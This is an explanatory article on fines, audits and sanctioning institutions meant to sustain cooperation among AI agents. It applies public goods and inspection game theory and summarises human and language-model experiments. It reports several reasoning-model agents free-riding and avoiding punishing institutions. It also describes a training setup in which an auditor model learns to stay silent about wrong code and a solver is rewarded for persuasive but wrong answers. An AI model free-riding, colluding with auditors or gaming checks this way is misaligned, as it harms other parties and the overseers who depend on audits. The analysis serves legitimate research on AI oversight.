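# Sanctions and Enforcement for Cooperation Among AI Agents

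## Free-riding and the institutions that punish it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can follow instructions, write messages and operate other software. People and firms use agents to shop, negotiate and write code, and agents that work for different owners often depend on a shared resource. Suppose seven shopping agents, each working for a different household, consult one open list of fraudulent sellers. Every household gains from a complete list, but investigating a seller costs the agent's own household money, while the report helps the other six households just as much. Each household therefore does better if its agent uses the list and leaves the investigating to others.

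Economists call such a list a public good, which means that nobody can keep people who don't contribute from using it, and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Ostrom (2009) takes this standard definition from the economist Paul Samuelson. Weather forecasts and fire protection are other examples. A fishery differs slightly because a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others, so Ostrom calls it a common-pool resource. Both kinds of resource invite free-riding, which means enjoying the shared benefit while contributing little or nothing.

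Human societies respond to free-riding with taxes, fines, audits and institutions whose members accept that they can be punished. Researchers have begun to try the same methods on AI agents, and much of that work builds on one laboratory game.

### The public goods game

Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a known factor and divides the result equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Write e for a player's endowment, c for that player's contribution, C for the sum of everyone's contributions, α for the multiplier and N for the number of players. Then

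payoff = (e − c) + α × C / N

The multiplier α must be larger than 1 and smaller than N. Because α is larger than 1, the group earns more in total when a player contributes a token than when the player keeps it. But the contributor gives up 1 token and gets back only α/N, which is less than 1. This is true whatever the other players do, so a player who cares only about its own tokens contributes nothing. If every player reasons this way, none can do better by changing only its own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

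*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) uses a public goods game in which seven language model agents each receive 20 tokens per round. Contributed tokens are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all seven. An agent that contributes one token gets back about 0.23, a net loss of 0.77, while the other six together gain about 1.37. If all seven contribute everything, the pool grows from 140 tokens to 224 and each agent ends the round with 32, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

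Now let one player hold on to its 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs. The pool of 120 grows to 192 and pays everyone about 27.4, so the free-rider ends with 47.4. It has gained 15.4 tokens over the 32 it would have had. The six contributors have lost about 4.6 each, and the group as a whole is 12 tokens poorer. (The paper's own totals are 20 tokens higher, 52 for full cooperation and 40 for universal free-riding, because they include a separate allowance for rewarding and punishing.)

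Larger groups strengthen the incentive to free-ride. With seventy players and the same multiplier, a contributed token returns about two hundredths of a token to its giver. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, derive the corresponding result for overuse: each of N users bears only 1/N of the damage it does, so its incentive to hold back weakens as N grows. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not provide a public good at all unless the group is quite small or something coerces them. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, calls this the zero contribution thesis and compares it with several decades of experiments. Contrary to the thesis, people typically contribute 40 to 60 percent of their endowment in the first round. Contributions then fall closer to what it predicts, and when the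 experimenter announces the final round, more than 70 percent of subjects give nothing in it.

In theory, repetition alone can sustain cooperation if nobody knows when the game will end. If every player contributes until somebody free-rides and then never contributes again, a would-be free-rider must weigh 47.4 tokens now and 20 in every later round against 32 in every round. Under the condition that Li and colleagues give, these payoffs sustain cooperation if players value a token next round at least 56 percent as much as a token now. But this punishment also hurts innocent players, and a single misread signal triggers it permanently. Ostrom and her colleagues coded dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found that users watched one another and penalised the offender, and that none of the systems relied on everyone withdrawing cooperation for good.

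### Sanctions and who imposes them

A sanction is a penalty or reward that others attach to an agent's conduct. A fine is a sanction that takes money or points. In the seven-player game, a fine of 0.78 tokens for every token withheld would be enough to make contributing the profitable choice if it were always imposed. When detection is uncertain, the deterrence condition requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from withholding.

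A sanction leaves an act possible but changes its consequences, while other rules make the act impossible. If the software that runs the game moved all 20 tokens into the pool before anyone could decide, nobody could free-ride and fines would be unnecessary. Engineers can block actions by software more often than legislators can block actions by people, since they can withhold a password or cap the number of requests an agent may send. But this works only for conduct that somebody foresaw and can block without also blocking legitimate work. Access controls also cannot prevent omissions, such as an agent's failure to investigate a fraudulent seller.

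A sanctioning institution is a group or body whose members can be punished or rewarded under known rules. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built, each agent chooses every round between a sanctioning institution and one without sanctions, and each institution shares its pool only among its own members. A member of the sanctioning institution can spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away. Taking tokens away is peer punishment, in which one participant punishes another at its own expense. Under central enforcement, a single designated authority punishes members, as a tax office does.

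### Who pays for the punishment

Peer punishment appears to require little of each player in this game. Each punishment token takes 3 from the free-rider, so five tokens still leave it 0.4 ahead, but six make free-riding a losing move. The six other players, who have each just lost 4.6 to the free-riding, could therefore make it unprofitable by spending one token each.

Yet a selfish member would not punish, because the contributions have already been made and the punisher recovers nothing it spends in that round. A free-rider who foresees this expects no penalty, so contributing nothing remains the equilibrium even though every member can punish.

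More rounds help somewhat. If the punishment persuades the free-rider to contribute next time, each of the other six gains about 4.6 tokens a round, and a peer that paid all six tokens by itself would have its money back after two rounds. But the five that paid nothing gain the same 4.6. Each peer would therefore rather that somebody else paid. (A peer that knew the other five would spend exactly one token each would have good reason to add the sixth, since its token would tip the balance. The agents cannot talk to one another, so none of them can know that.)

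Second-order free-riding means leaving others to punish free-riders. Price et al. (2002), who study how evolution could have produced human cooperation, conclude that punishment is itself a public good and that those who leave it to others end up better off than those who punish. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi had already called a sanctioning system a public good in the title of a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*. In his experiment, subjects playing a public goods game could choose to pay towards a sanctioning institution, as described in *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014).

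Yamagishi later repeated the study with 48 four-person groups of North Americans and got the same main results. The Americans trusted one another more than his Japanese subjects had, and cooperated more when there was no sanctioning system. He had also predicted that the two nationalities would pay different amounts towards such a system, but found no such difference. Willingness to fund enforcement is evidently a different trait from willingness to cooperate. Ostrom goes further, reporting that in experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan, the people who trusted others least at the start were more willing to pay for sanctions, and often became strong cooperators once sanctions existed.

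Central enforcement makes shirkers easier to catch, but it does not end free-riding, because somebody has to fund the authority. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, observe that people acting alone usually refuse to punish cooperators who will not punish, whereas modern states punish tax evaders as well as other free-riders. They asked whether people who would never do this themselves would choose an authority that does it for them, and concluded from a mathematical model and an experiment that democratic decisions can establish one. Another remedy is to reward the enforcers. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, describes a model of farmers who share an irrigation canal, in which water theft stays in check only if the reward for catching a thief is large enough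 to make watching worthwhile.

### Agreements with and without enforcement

Punishment also destroys resources. Punishers spend 6 tokens to cancel the free-rider's gain, and the free-rider loses 18. The total of 24 is twice the 12 that the group lost to the free-riding. A group that punishes often without changing anyone's behaviour would be better off tolerating its free-riders.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports the experiment that shows this most clearly. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who thought that agreements without force behind them were mere words. Groups of eight students divided their tokens between an activity with a fixed return and a common-pool resource whose return fell as the group invested more in it. A group earned most when it invested a total of 36 tokens in the resource. If every player acts selfishly, the predicted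 total is 64, which yields 39 percent of the best possible return. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another player, and some could do both. Ostrom's 2002 chapter gives the results for players with 25 tokens each, drawn from the three researchers' 1994 book. Yields are percentages of the best possible group return, and defection is the rate at which players broke their agreements.

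| What the players could do | Yield | Yield after fees and fines | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21 | 21 | no agreement |
| Talk once | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| Talk before every round | 73 | 73 | 13 |
| Fine, without talking | 37 | 9 | no agreement |
| Talk once, then fine under an imposed system | 85 | 67 | not given |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93 | 90 | 4 |

Fines without talk raised the yield, but the fines cost more than the gain. Subjects fined too much, and some apparently fined people they suspected of having fined them. Talk without fines did far better than fines without talk, contrary to Hobbes and to standard game theory, which holds that unenforceable promises have no effect. The famous result is the 90 percent in the bottom row, but that row covers only the groups that voted for fines, and groups that can agree on fines may have been more cooperative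 to begin with.

A later experiment casts more doubt on peer punishment. Linear games like the one above, in which every token in the pool is worth the same, favor peer punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* tests it in a nonlinear setting, which its authors consider more realistic. There, peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, with or without an agreement, and agreements worked without it.

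Enforcement from outside can also backfire. Ostrom recounts a field experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) with Colombian villagers who live off nearby forests. Five villages could discuss how much to harvest. Five others received a rule that set the harvest at the best level for the group, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. Villagers under the rule harvested more than those who had only talked. The rule was weak, so the result is little evidence about strong ones. Still, the human evidence favours sanctions that a group has discussed and chosen over sanctions imposed from outside. In the seven-agent game, AI agents can choose whether to join the institution that punishes, but they cannot discuss anything.

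### Two routes to cooperation

A designer who wants the seven agents to contribute can change the agents or the game. Changing the agents means building ones that value the common good. An agent that contributes a token loses 0.77 tokens, while the others together gain 1.37, so it will contribute if it values a token in another player's hands at 56 percent or more of a token in its own. Changing the game means adding an institution that makes contributing profitable even for an agent that places no value on what the others get.

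Generous agents would cost less than punishing free-riders if everyone used them. But agents act for different people. A developer, the firm that builds a model, can shape only its own product, and a deployer, the person or firm that uses an agent based on that model, can instruct the agent to put its owner's interests first. An agent that contributes everything in a group with six free-riders ends the round with 4.6 tokens, while each free-rider ends with 24.6. A deployer who sees those figures will be tempted to switch to a less generous agent.

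Designers cannot count on models becoming more cooperative as they improve. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no cooperative goal and found that some models contributed steadily, while several reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, often did not. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cooperate more or less. This uncertainty is much of the reason designers of AI agents have turned to institutions, looking for something that does not depend on the model's disposition.

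Ostrom explains the human results by assuming a mixed population in which some people are always selfish, many contribute as long as enough others do, and a few will pay to punish free-riders. When nothing restrains the selfish, the conditional contributors gradually stop contributing and the shared pool empties. Sanctioning a few free-riders can therefore keep a much larger number of people contributing. This kind of institution works even if agents aren't good, provided that a fine takes away something they or the people who deployed them care about.

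## Fines and audits: when a penalty deters

A fine deters free-riding only if it is large and frequent enough to outweigh the gains. The usual way to work out how large and how frequent comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when it offers them more expected utility than any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits, and an enforcer can change the costs.

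### The deterrence condition

Let g be the gain from a violation, p the probability that the violator has to pay for it, and F the fine. A violator always gets g and pays F a fraction p of the time, so on average it ends up g − pF ahead of an agent that complied. A self-interested agent therefore complies if

pF ≥ g

In the seven-player game, the gain from free-riding, g, is about 15.4 tokens, whatever the others do. If a fine cannot exceed the 47.4 tokens that a lone free-rider holds, even the largest possible fine deters free-riding only when at least 15.4/47.4 of violators, or about a third, are fined. With a fine of 30 tokens, that share rises to just over half.

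The condition is harder to meet in a group that has stopped cooperating. When nobody contributes, each agent holds only 20 tokens, so even an enforcer that takes all 20 must catch 77 percent of free-riders to deter them. Restarting cooperation may therefore require more than twice as many audits as maintaining it, unless the agents have savings from earlier rounds that the enforcer can take.

An audit is a check of an agent's conduct, made with some probability, that can lead to a sanction. Audits make mistakes. If agents that contributed pay the fine anyway with probability a, complying costs them aF on average, and the condition becomes

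(p − a)F ≥ g

If the fine is 30 tokens and auditors wrongly fine contributors 5 percent of the time, audits must catch about 56 percent of violations to deter free-riding. Each contributor also loses an average of 1.5 tokens a round to wrongful fines. An auditor that fines contributors as often as free-riders deters nobody, however large the fine, because contributing does not reduce an agent's chance of being fined.

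If nobody is fined wrongly, the incentive depends only on the product of p and F, so an enforcer can halve the audits and double the fine without changing it. Audits need staff and equipment, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker concludes that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those enormously. In the seven-player game, however, if audits caught 1 percent of free-riders, the fine would have to be about 1,540 tokens. That is more than thirty times what a free-rider holds, and it would ruin any contributor who was fined by mistake. Becker also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the penalty is severe.

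The condition also assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse offender responds more to a larger fine, while one who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of being fined. Becker cites studies of seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had the greater effect, and infers that offenders there liked risk. Designers cannot assume that a language model agent either likes or dislikes risk, so they should leave some margin above the minimum the condition requires.

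To deter free-riding with a fine of 30 and accurate audits, a central authority must check each agent about half the time, which means 3.6 audits a round for seven agents. The group earns 84 tokens more a round when everyone contributes than when nobody does, so the audits are worthwhile if each costs less than about 23 tokens.

### When the auditor also chooses

So far p has been fixed, but an auditor decides whether to audit and may have its own reasons not to. Game theorists study this situation as the inspection game.

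Suppose that each audit costs the auditor 2 tokens, that catching a free-rider earns it 10, that audits never err, and that the fine is 30. If the agent always contributes, the auditor spends 2 tokens on every check for nothing, so it stops checking. Once it stops, the agent gains 15.4 by free-riding. Now every audit earns the auditor 8 tokens, so it starts again, and the agent goes back to contributing. Neither side can settle on one action. In the only equilibrium both act at random, each at the rate that leaves the other with no reason to prefer one action:

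audit rate = g / F = 15.4 / 30, or about 51 percent

violation rate = cost of an audit / reward for a catch = 2 / 10, or 20 percent

At equilibrium, the violation rate does not depend on the size of the fine. If the fine rises to 45 tokens, the audit rate falls to 34 percent and the violation rate stays at 20 percent. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) reached the same conclusion about crime in general, that a heavier penalty leads the police to enforce the law less often and does not change how often crimes occur. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as a force of nature. A driver deciding whether to speed makes this mistake if she treats the police patrol like the weather, because the police also consider what drivers will do.

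Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in a model of farmers who share an irrigation canal, where a heavier fine for stealing water leads to less watching.

The violation rate depends on the auditor's own payoff. If an audit costs 1 token instead of 2, violations fall from 20 percent to 10. Penalising the auditor for checking innocent agents has the opposite effect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a penalty in its version of the game. Under its formula, a charge of 3 tokens for each audit of a contributor would raise violations from 20 percent to 38. A platform that disciplines its auditors for checking honest customers may therefore increase dishonesty among its customers.

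Some political scientists disputed Tsebelis's argument. In *Crime and Punishment*, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated whether a single encounter between two players is an adequate model, and Bianco argued for a repeated game. Laboratory evidence supports half of Tsebelis's result. In the experiments that Agarwal and colleagues review, higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Fines can therefore still deter people, but a designer should expect that raising them will make auditors less diligent.

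The paradox also depends on the auditor deciding afresh each time. If it can instead commit in advance to checking 52 percent of agents, whatever it expects to find, then with a fine of 30 tokens free-riding loses money on average, and every self-interested agent contributes. The auditor checks almost exactly as often as it did in the equilibrium, yet violations drop from 20 percent to none. Higher fines also become useful again, because with a fine of 45 tokens the auditor only needs to commit to checking 35 percent of agents.

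Such a promise is hard to keep, because an auditor that has found only contributors for a month would like to save its 2 tokens, and agents that expect it to give in will free-ride. A program can help by selecting agents at random and running the checks without anyone deciding each day whether they are worthwhile. Agents would still need some reason to believe that the program is running and that its owner will not quietly turn it off. Another remedy from the economics of auditing, which Agarwal and colleagues mention, is to delegate the checks to a supervisor that is rewarded separately for making them, though the supervisor could then collude with the agents it checks.

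### A fine read as a price

The deterrence condition assumes that introducing a fine changes nothing else about the situation. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, report a field study in which this assumption failed. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract specified no consequence for lateness.

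After four weeks of observation, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (then about 2.70 dollars) per child for pick-ups ten or more minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Parents could be sure that the staff would notice, so p was effectively 1. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the results for individual centres gives these weekly numbers of late pick-ups per centre.

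| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The deterrence condition can explain why a small fine has no effect, but not why it makes the conduct more common.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. Perhaps the fine gave parents information. Before it, a parent who was often late could not know what the centre might do, and it might even have expelled the child. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents still believed this once the fine had gone. Or perhaps the fine changed the social meaning of being late. Parents who had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness not to be abused now saw it as a service on sale,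 and bought as much as they wanted. The researchers say that their data cannot decide between the two. The explanation from information accounts more easily for the last four weeks, since parents who thought of lateness as a purchase might have been expected to become more considerate again when the price disappeared. (The researchers have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity," to cover it.)

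The fine was small and was tested in only six centres in one city. A baby-sitter there earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini do not doubt that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

An agent built only to maximise its owner's earnings would treat every fine as a price from the start, because it has no sense of obligation for the fine to displace. Publishing a list of penalties can still change its behaviour. If it had been avoiding a violation because the platform might close its account, and it learns from the list that the fine is 10 tokens, it may begin to violate whenever the gain exceeds 10. An agent based on a language model might also refrain from something because its instructions forbid it, and attaching a small fine could turn the prohibition into an option. The behaviour of parents in Haifa is a reason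 to test a fine against a plain prohibition before relying on it, though it is not evidence that language models respond the same way.

Sometimes it is enough to put a price on free-riding rather than prohibit it. A free-rider in the seven-player game costs the other six a total of 27.4 tokens and gains only 15.4. If its expected fine is 27.4 and the money goes to the other six, they are no worse off on average, and a self-interested agent would not free-ride. A price is a poor substitute for a prohibition when the harm is hard to measure or money cannot repair it.

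### Penalties that grow with repetition

The day-care fine was the same for the twentieth late pick-up as for the first. Graduated sanctions instead start small and grow with repeated violations, so an agent cannot keep repeating a violation for the same penalty. They are one of Ostrom's design principles for institutions that manage shared resources. In Li and colleagues' formal version, the sanction in each round increases with the number of violations already on the agent's record. The early penalties act mainly as warnings and give the agent a chance to correct its conduct.

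The main advantage of fines over permanent exclusion is that a contributor who is punished by mistake stays in the group. Suppose audits wrongly report a contributor in 5 percent of rounds and correctly report a free-rider in 56 percent, and the group permanently expels an agent after a single report. A contributor then has a 40 percent chance of expulsion within ten rounds. With seven contributors, the first wrongful expulsion comes after about three rounds on average, and each one leaves fewer agents paying into the pool.

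Suppose the first two reports bring only a warning and a modest fine, and expulsion requires three reports within ten rounds. A contributor has about a 1 percent chance of receiving three reports in its first ten rounds, while an agent that free-rides in every round has about a 98 percent chance. The more lenient rule hardly helps persistent free-riders, but it prevents nearly all wrongful expulsions.

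These figures assume that errors are independent. An auditor that misreads a model's harmless habit will misread it every time, so three reports against that agent are little better evidence than one. Such errors are likely when many agents run on the same model, because they will share the habit. A group could reduce the risk by having a different auditor, or a person, examine the third report.

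A lenient first penalty also may not deter an agent that intends to violate once and then leave, because that penalty may be far below what the deterrence condition requires. If the first report brings a fine of 5 tokens and audits catch 56 percent of violations, an agent that free-rides once pays 2.8 tokens on average and earns 15.4. Graduated sanctions deter agents that expect to stay, but only if the record of past violations stays attached to the agent. Otherwise, an owner can register the same agent again under a new name and pay only the first penalty each time.

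Li and colleagues also infer from the deterrence condition that a group can keep its penalties low if it monitors frequently. This favours AI agents to some extent, since their actions often leave digital records that another program can check easily. Easy checks also reduce the number of violations in the inspection game, unlike heavy fines.

### Enforcement during training

A penalty can act during training, before anyone deploys the agent. Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's reasoning to this stage. A model called the solver answers a question, and a model called the auditor decides whether to challenge the answer. The researchers assume that ordinary training gives the solver some extra reward for answers that are persuasive but wrong. This extra reward corresponds to g. The fine F is the difference between the reward for an answer that passes and the reward for one that an audit finds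 to be wrong. Training pushes the solver towards good answers only if F multiplied by the audit rate exceeds g.

The fine here changes how training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the penalised answer becomes less likely. It takes nothing from an owner, and the solver does not have to understand the penalty or worry about it.

Because the auditor also learns, it and the solver are again in an inspection game. As the solver improves, auditing it earns less reward, so the auditor learns to stop. Agarwal and colleagues show that in the basic version of their game, two models that learn gradually may not settle at the mixed equilibrium. They therefore propose to keep changing the rewards while the models adapt. A separate program, the controller, picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, measures how good the outcomes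 are for the human in charge, and picks again.

The researchers tested this on programming problems, using copies of a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as solver and auditor. The solver could write a program or decline. The auditor could write one test designed to expose a bug, or stay silent. Before training, 61.9 percent of all the solver's responses to held-out problems were wrong programs. Training with the controller reduced this to 28.6 percent. Training with two fixed sets of rewards, or training the solver alone, left it between 59.8 and 62.2 percent. The researchers' reported 52 percent reduction is relative to the best of these alternatives.

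Much of the improvement came from the solver declining more often. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer the problems it would have declined, it failed on 86 percent of them, compared with 58 percent of all problems, so it was mostly declining the right ones. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent programming-contest problems, the controller's solver gave 32 percent fewer wrong programs than one trained with simple fixed rewards. But it also solved fewer problems, and by the researchers' measure of value it did worse than the untrained model. The researchers ran each training method only once, and programming is unusually easy to audit because a computer can run the code.

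In the run with the default fixed rewards, the auditor stayed silent 99.7 percent of the time midway through training, and undetected errors dominated the results. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the tension in the inspection game, since auditing was no longer worthwhile once correct answers became common. That can explain only part of the result, because about 60 percent of the solver's responses on the held-out problems were still wrong programs. The default rewards also deducted 2 points from the auditor for an invalid test and nothing for keeping silent about a bug. An auditor that found it hard to write a good test therefore had an incentive to keep silent, however many bugs there were.

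It is also unclear why the controller did better. It used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and by the end rated them all almost equally. Perhaps the benefit came from varying the rewards, which would make it hard for either model to get stuck in a bad pattern of behavior, rather than from finding the best set. Comparing the controller with random switching over several runs would help distinguish these explanations.

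Agarwal and colleagues also propose a form of commitment for cases where no computer can verify the answer. A judge, which could be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random draw happens after both models have acted and stays hidden from them, so an auditor that never flags anything cannot hide every error, and it is penalized for any the judge finds. The random share still has to be large enough for a feasible fine to deter free-riding. In the seven-player game, if the auditor flags nothing and the judge reviews a random 5 percent of agents, the fine would have to reach 308 tokens to make free-riding unprofitable, but the free-rider has only 47.4.

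## Whether AI agents join institutions that can punish them

When AI agents work for owners in different firms and countries, nobody may have the power to fine them all, and an institution can punish only those that join. A self-interested agent has a reason to stay out, because only members can lose tokens to punishment. But it may still want to join if the threat of punishment makes the other members contribute.

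### What people choose

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 people played a public goods game in seven groups of twelve. They could choose between an institution whose members could reward and punish one another and one without sanctions. Participants were averse to the sanctioning institution at first, but they gradually moved into it and cooperated strongly there, while the other institution emptied.

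The three researchers write that the entire population migrated. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who use the study as their human benchmark, put the figure for the final rounds at 92.9 percent, or 78 of the 84 participants. They report an average human contribution of 18.3 out of 20 tokens. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* reports that the result replicated in an exact repetition with 1,008 participants in seven laboratories.

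In the seven-agent game, the two institutions keep separate pools, so an agent that stays out of the one that punishes also gives up any share of what its members contribute. Many public goods benefit outsiders too. For example, the open list of fraudulent sellers helps every household, whether or not its agent belongs to an institution that punishes agents for not investigating.

### When outsiders share the benefit

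Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied how players form institutions of their own in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. The seven-player game shows who would join if outsiders also benefited. Suppose that there is a single pool, that members contribute all 20 tokens because a fine makes withholding unprofitable, and that outsiders contribute nothing but still receive their seventh of the pool. If running the institution costs nothing and it has s members, then

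member's payoff = 1.6 × 20 × s / 7, or about 4.57 × s

outsider's payoff = 20 + 4.57 × s

Without an institution, everyone keeps 20 tokens. Four selfish agents would not form one, because each would end with only 18.3. Five members would each end with 22.9, so five is the smallest institution that leaves its members better off. An institution of five is also stable. If one member left, the remaining four would do better to disband, and the one that left would end with 20 tokens instead of 22.9. Neither of the two outsiders would want to join as the sixth member, because its tokens would drop from 42.9 to 27.4.

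The calculation does not determine which five agents join. Each would rather be one of the two outsiders, so all seven may wait for the others to go first. If all seven joined, each would get 32 tokens, but any member could then leave and get 47.4, provided the other six carried on without it.

The seven agents can remove the temptation to stay out by agreeing that the institution starts only if all of them join. An agent that stays out then gets 20 tokens instead of 32, so joining is in its own interest. But the rule also lets a single faulty or stubborn agent block cooperation for the whole group. The same trade-off arises in voluntary accords among AI firms if firms that refuse to sign still benefit.

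### The experiment with seven agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test the harder case, in which agents can benefit from an institution without joining it. Each group of seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds. Members of the sanctioning institution saw each other's contributions before deciding on rewards and punishments.

Each agent saw its own choices, stated reasons and payoffs from the previous five rounds, along with anonymous data on what everyone in both institutions had done and earned. Agents got new identification numbers every round, so they could not take revenge on a particular punisher or build a reputation. The prompts contained no goal, cooperative or selfish, but they included an instruction to think hard about the best strategy and showed the agent's cumulative payoff, which may have encouraged it to treat earnings as the goal.

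The researchers tested four models that they call traditional, meaning not trained to reason at length: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They also tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, the last at low, medium and high reasoning settings. They ran most configurations five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini-high only once because of the cost. One run of o1-preview cost about 55 dollars, compared with 28 cents for Llama. All runs took place between January and March 2025.

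### What a selfish agent should choose

In the paper's formal description, members of the sanctioning institution receive a second allowance of 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments, and they keep whatever they do not spend. If outsiders did not get this allowance, an agent that never sanctioned anybody would gain 20 tokens a round by joining, and high participation would be weak evidence of agents' attitudes to punishment.

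The reported payoffs indicate that agents outside the sanctioning institution also received the 20-token allowance. The o1-mini agents chose that institution 28 percent of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average. If only members had received the allowance, these agents could have averaged at most about 28.8 tokens a round, but they averaged 39.8. An o1-preview agent also noted that free-riders in the sanction-free institution consistently received 40 tokens. Joining therefore brought no bonus, and a selfish agent had to weigh the risk of punishment against the chance that other members would contribute more.

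An agent that is alone in an institution and contributes all 20 tokens gets back the whole multiplied pool of 32. It ends the round with 52 tokens including the allowance, as much as each agent earns when all seven cooperate. In an institution of two, an agent gets back only 0.8 of each token it contributes, so free-riding again earns more than contributing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe universal free-riding, which earns each agent 40 tokens, as the Nash equilibrium. This is right for the contribution stage of a game with one institution, but not for the game with two. If all seven agents are free-riding in the sanction-free institution, any of them could move to the empty sanctioning institution, contribute everything and earn 52. The advantage might not last, because a second agent could follow, contribute nothing and earn 56 before any punishment, leaving the first with 36.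 Still, a selfish agent that calculates well has a reason to try the sanctioning institution whenever it is empty, as one o1-preview agent worked out in round 14.

### What the models chose

The table gives the main results, including the human benchmark. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Chose the sanctioning institution (%) | Average contribution | Free-riding (%) | Punishments per reward |
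|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9 (final rounds) | 18.3 | not given | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6 | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0 | 5.4 | 69.3 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6 | 9.2 | 51.4 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini-low | 42.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini-medium | 100.0 | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
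| o3-mini-high (one run) | 70.5 | 12.6 | 29.5 | 0.88 |

Three of the four traditional models joined the sanctioning institution almost every time, but only Llama contributed as much as people did. The researchers sort the models into four patterns and class all the traditional ones as increasingly cooperative. One Llama agent, for example, gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 in the sixth. GPT-4o-mini fits this pattern less well because, although it contributed a good deal, it chose the sanctioning institution only 59 percent of the time.

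Only o1-mini showed the second pattern, increasing defection. One of its agents first joined the sanctioning institution, hoping to encourage others, and contributed 10 tokens, half of what it had. Its payoff that round was about minus 10.7, which it blamed on punishment by other members. Without sanctions, it would have earned about 46, assuming the others also gave about 10 tokens. It then moved to the sanction-free institution, so it opted out after a heavy loss rather than by reasoning from the rules alone. It contributed nothing there and was still free-riding in round 10.

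The low and medium settings of o3-mini showed the third pattern, which the researchers call "no change." In one group on the medium setting, every agent joined the sanctioning institution in all 15 rounds, gave 10 tokens each time and never used a sanction. Each earned 46 tokens a round out of a possible 52. Universal membership did not raise contributions there, because the members treated 10 tokens as the norm and saw nothing to punish.

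The remaining two configurations, o1-preview and o3-mini-high, were unstable. An o1-preview agent left the sanctioning institution in round 4 for what it considered a guaranteed 40 tokens, later returned, and earned 66 in round 9, helped by rewards from other members. These were the only two configurations run just once, so the evidence for this pattern comes from two groups.

### Does reasoning make agents opt out?

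In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, traditional models chose the sanctioning institution 89 percent of the time and reasoning models 58 percent, counting each configuration equally. The gap is large, but it does not show that reasoning caused it, despite what the title suggests.

Only o3-mini can be compared with itself at different amounts of reasoning. From the low to the medium to the high setting, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while its participation went from 43 to 100 to 70 percent. If more reasoning led agents to opt out, o3-mini should have joined most often at the low setting, but it joined least often there. It did free-ride most at the high setting, though that is hard to interpret from a single run.

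The other comparisons are between models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, such as size and training data. All of the reasoning models come from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, joined less often than o3-mini did on the medium and high settings.

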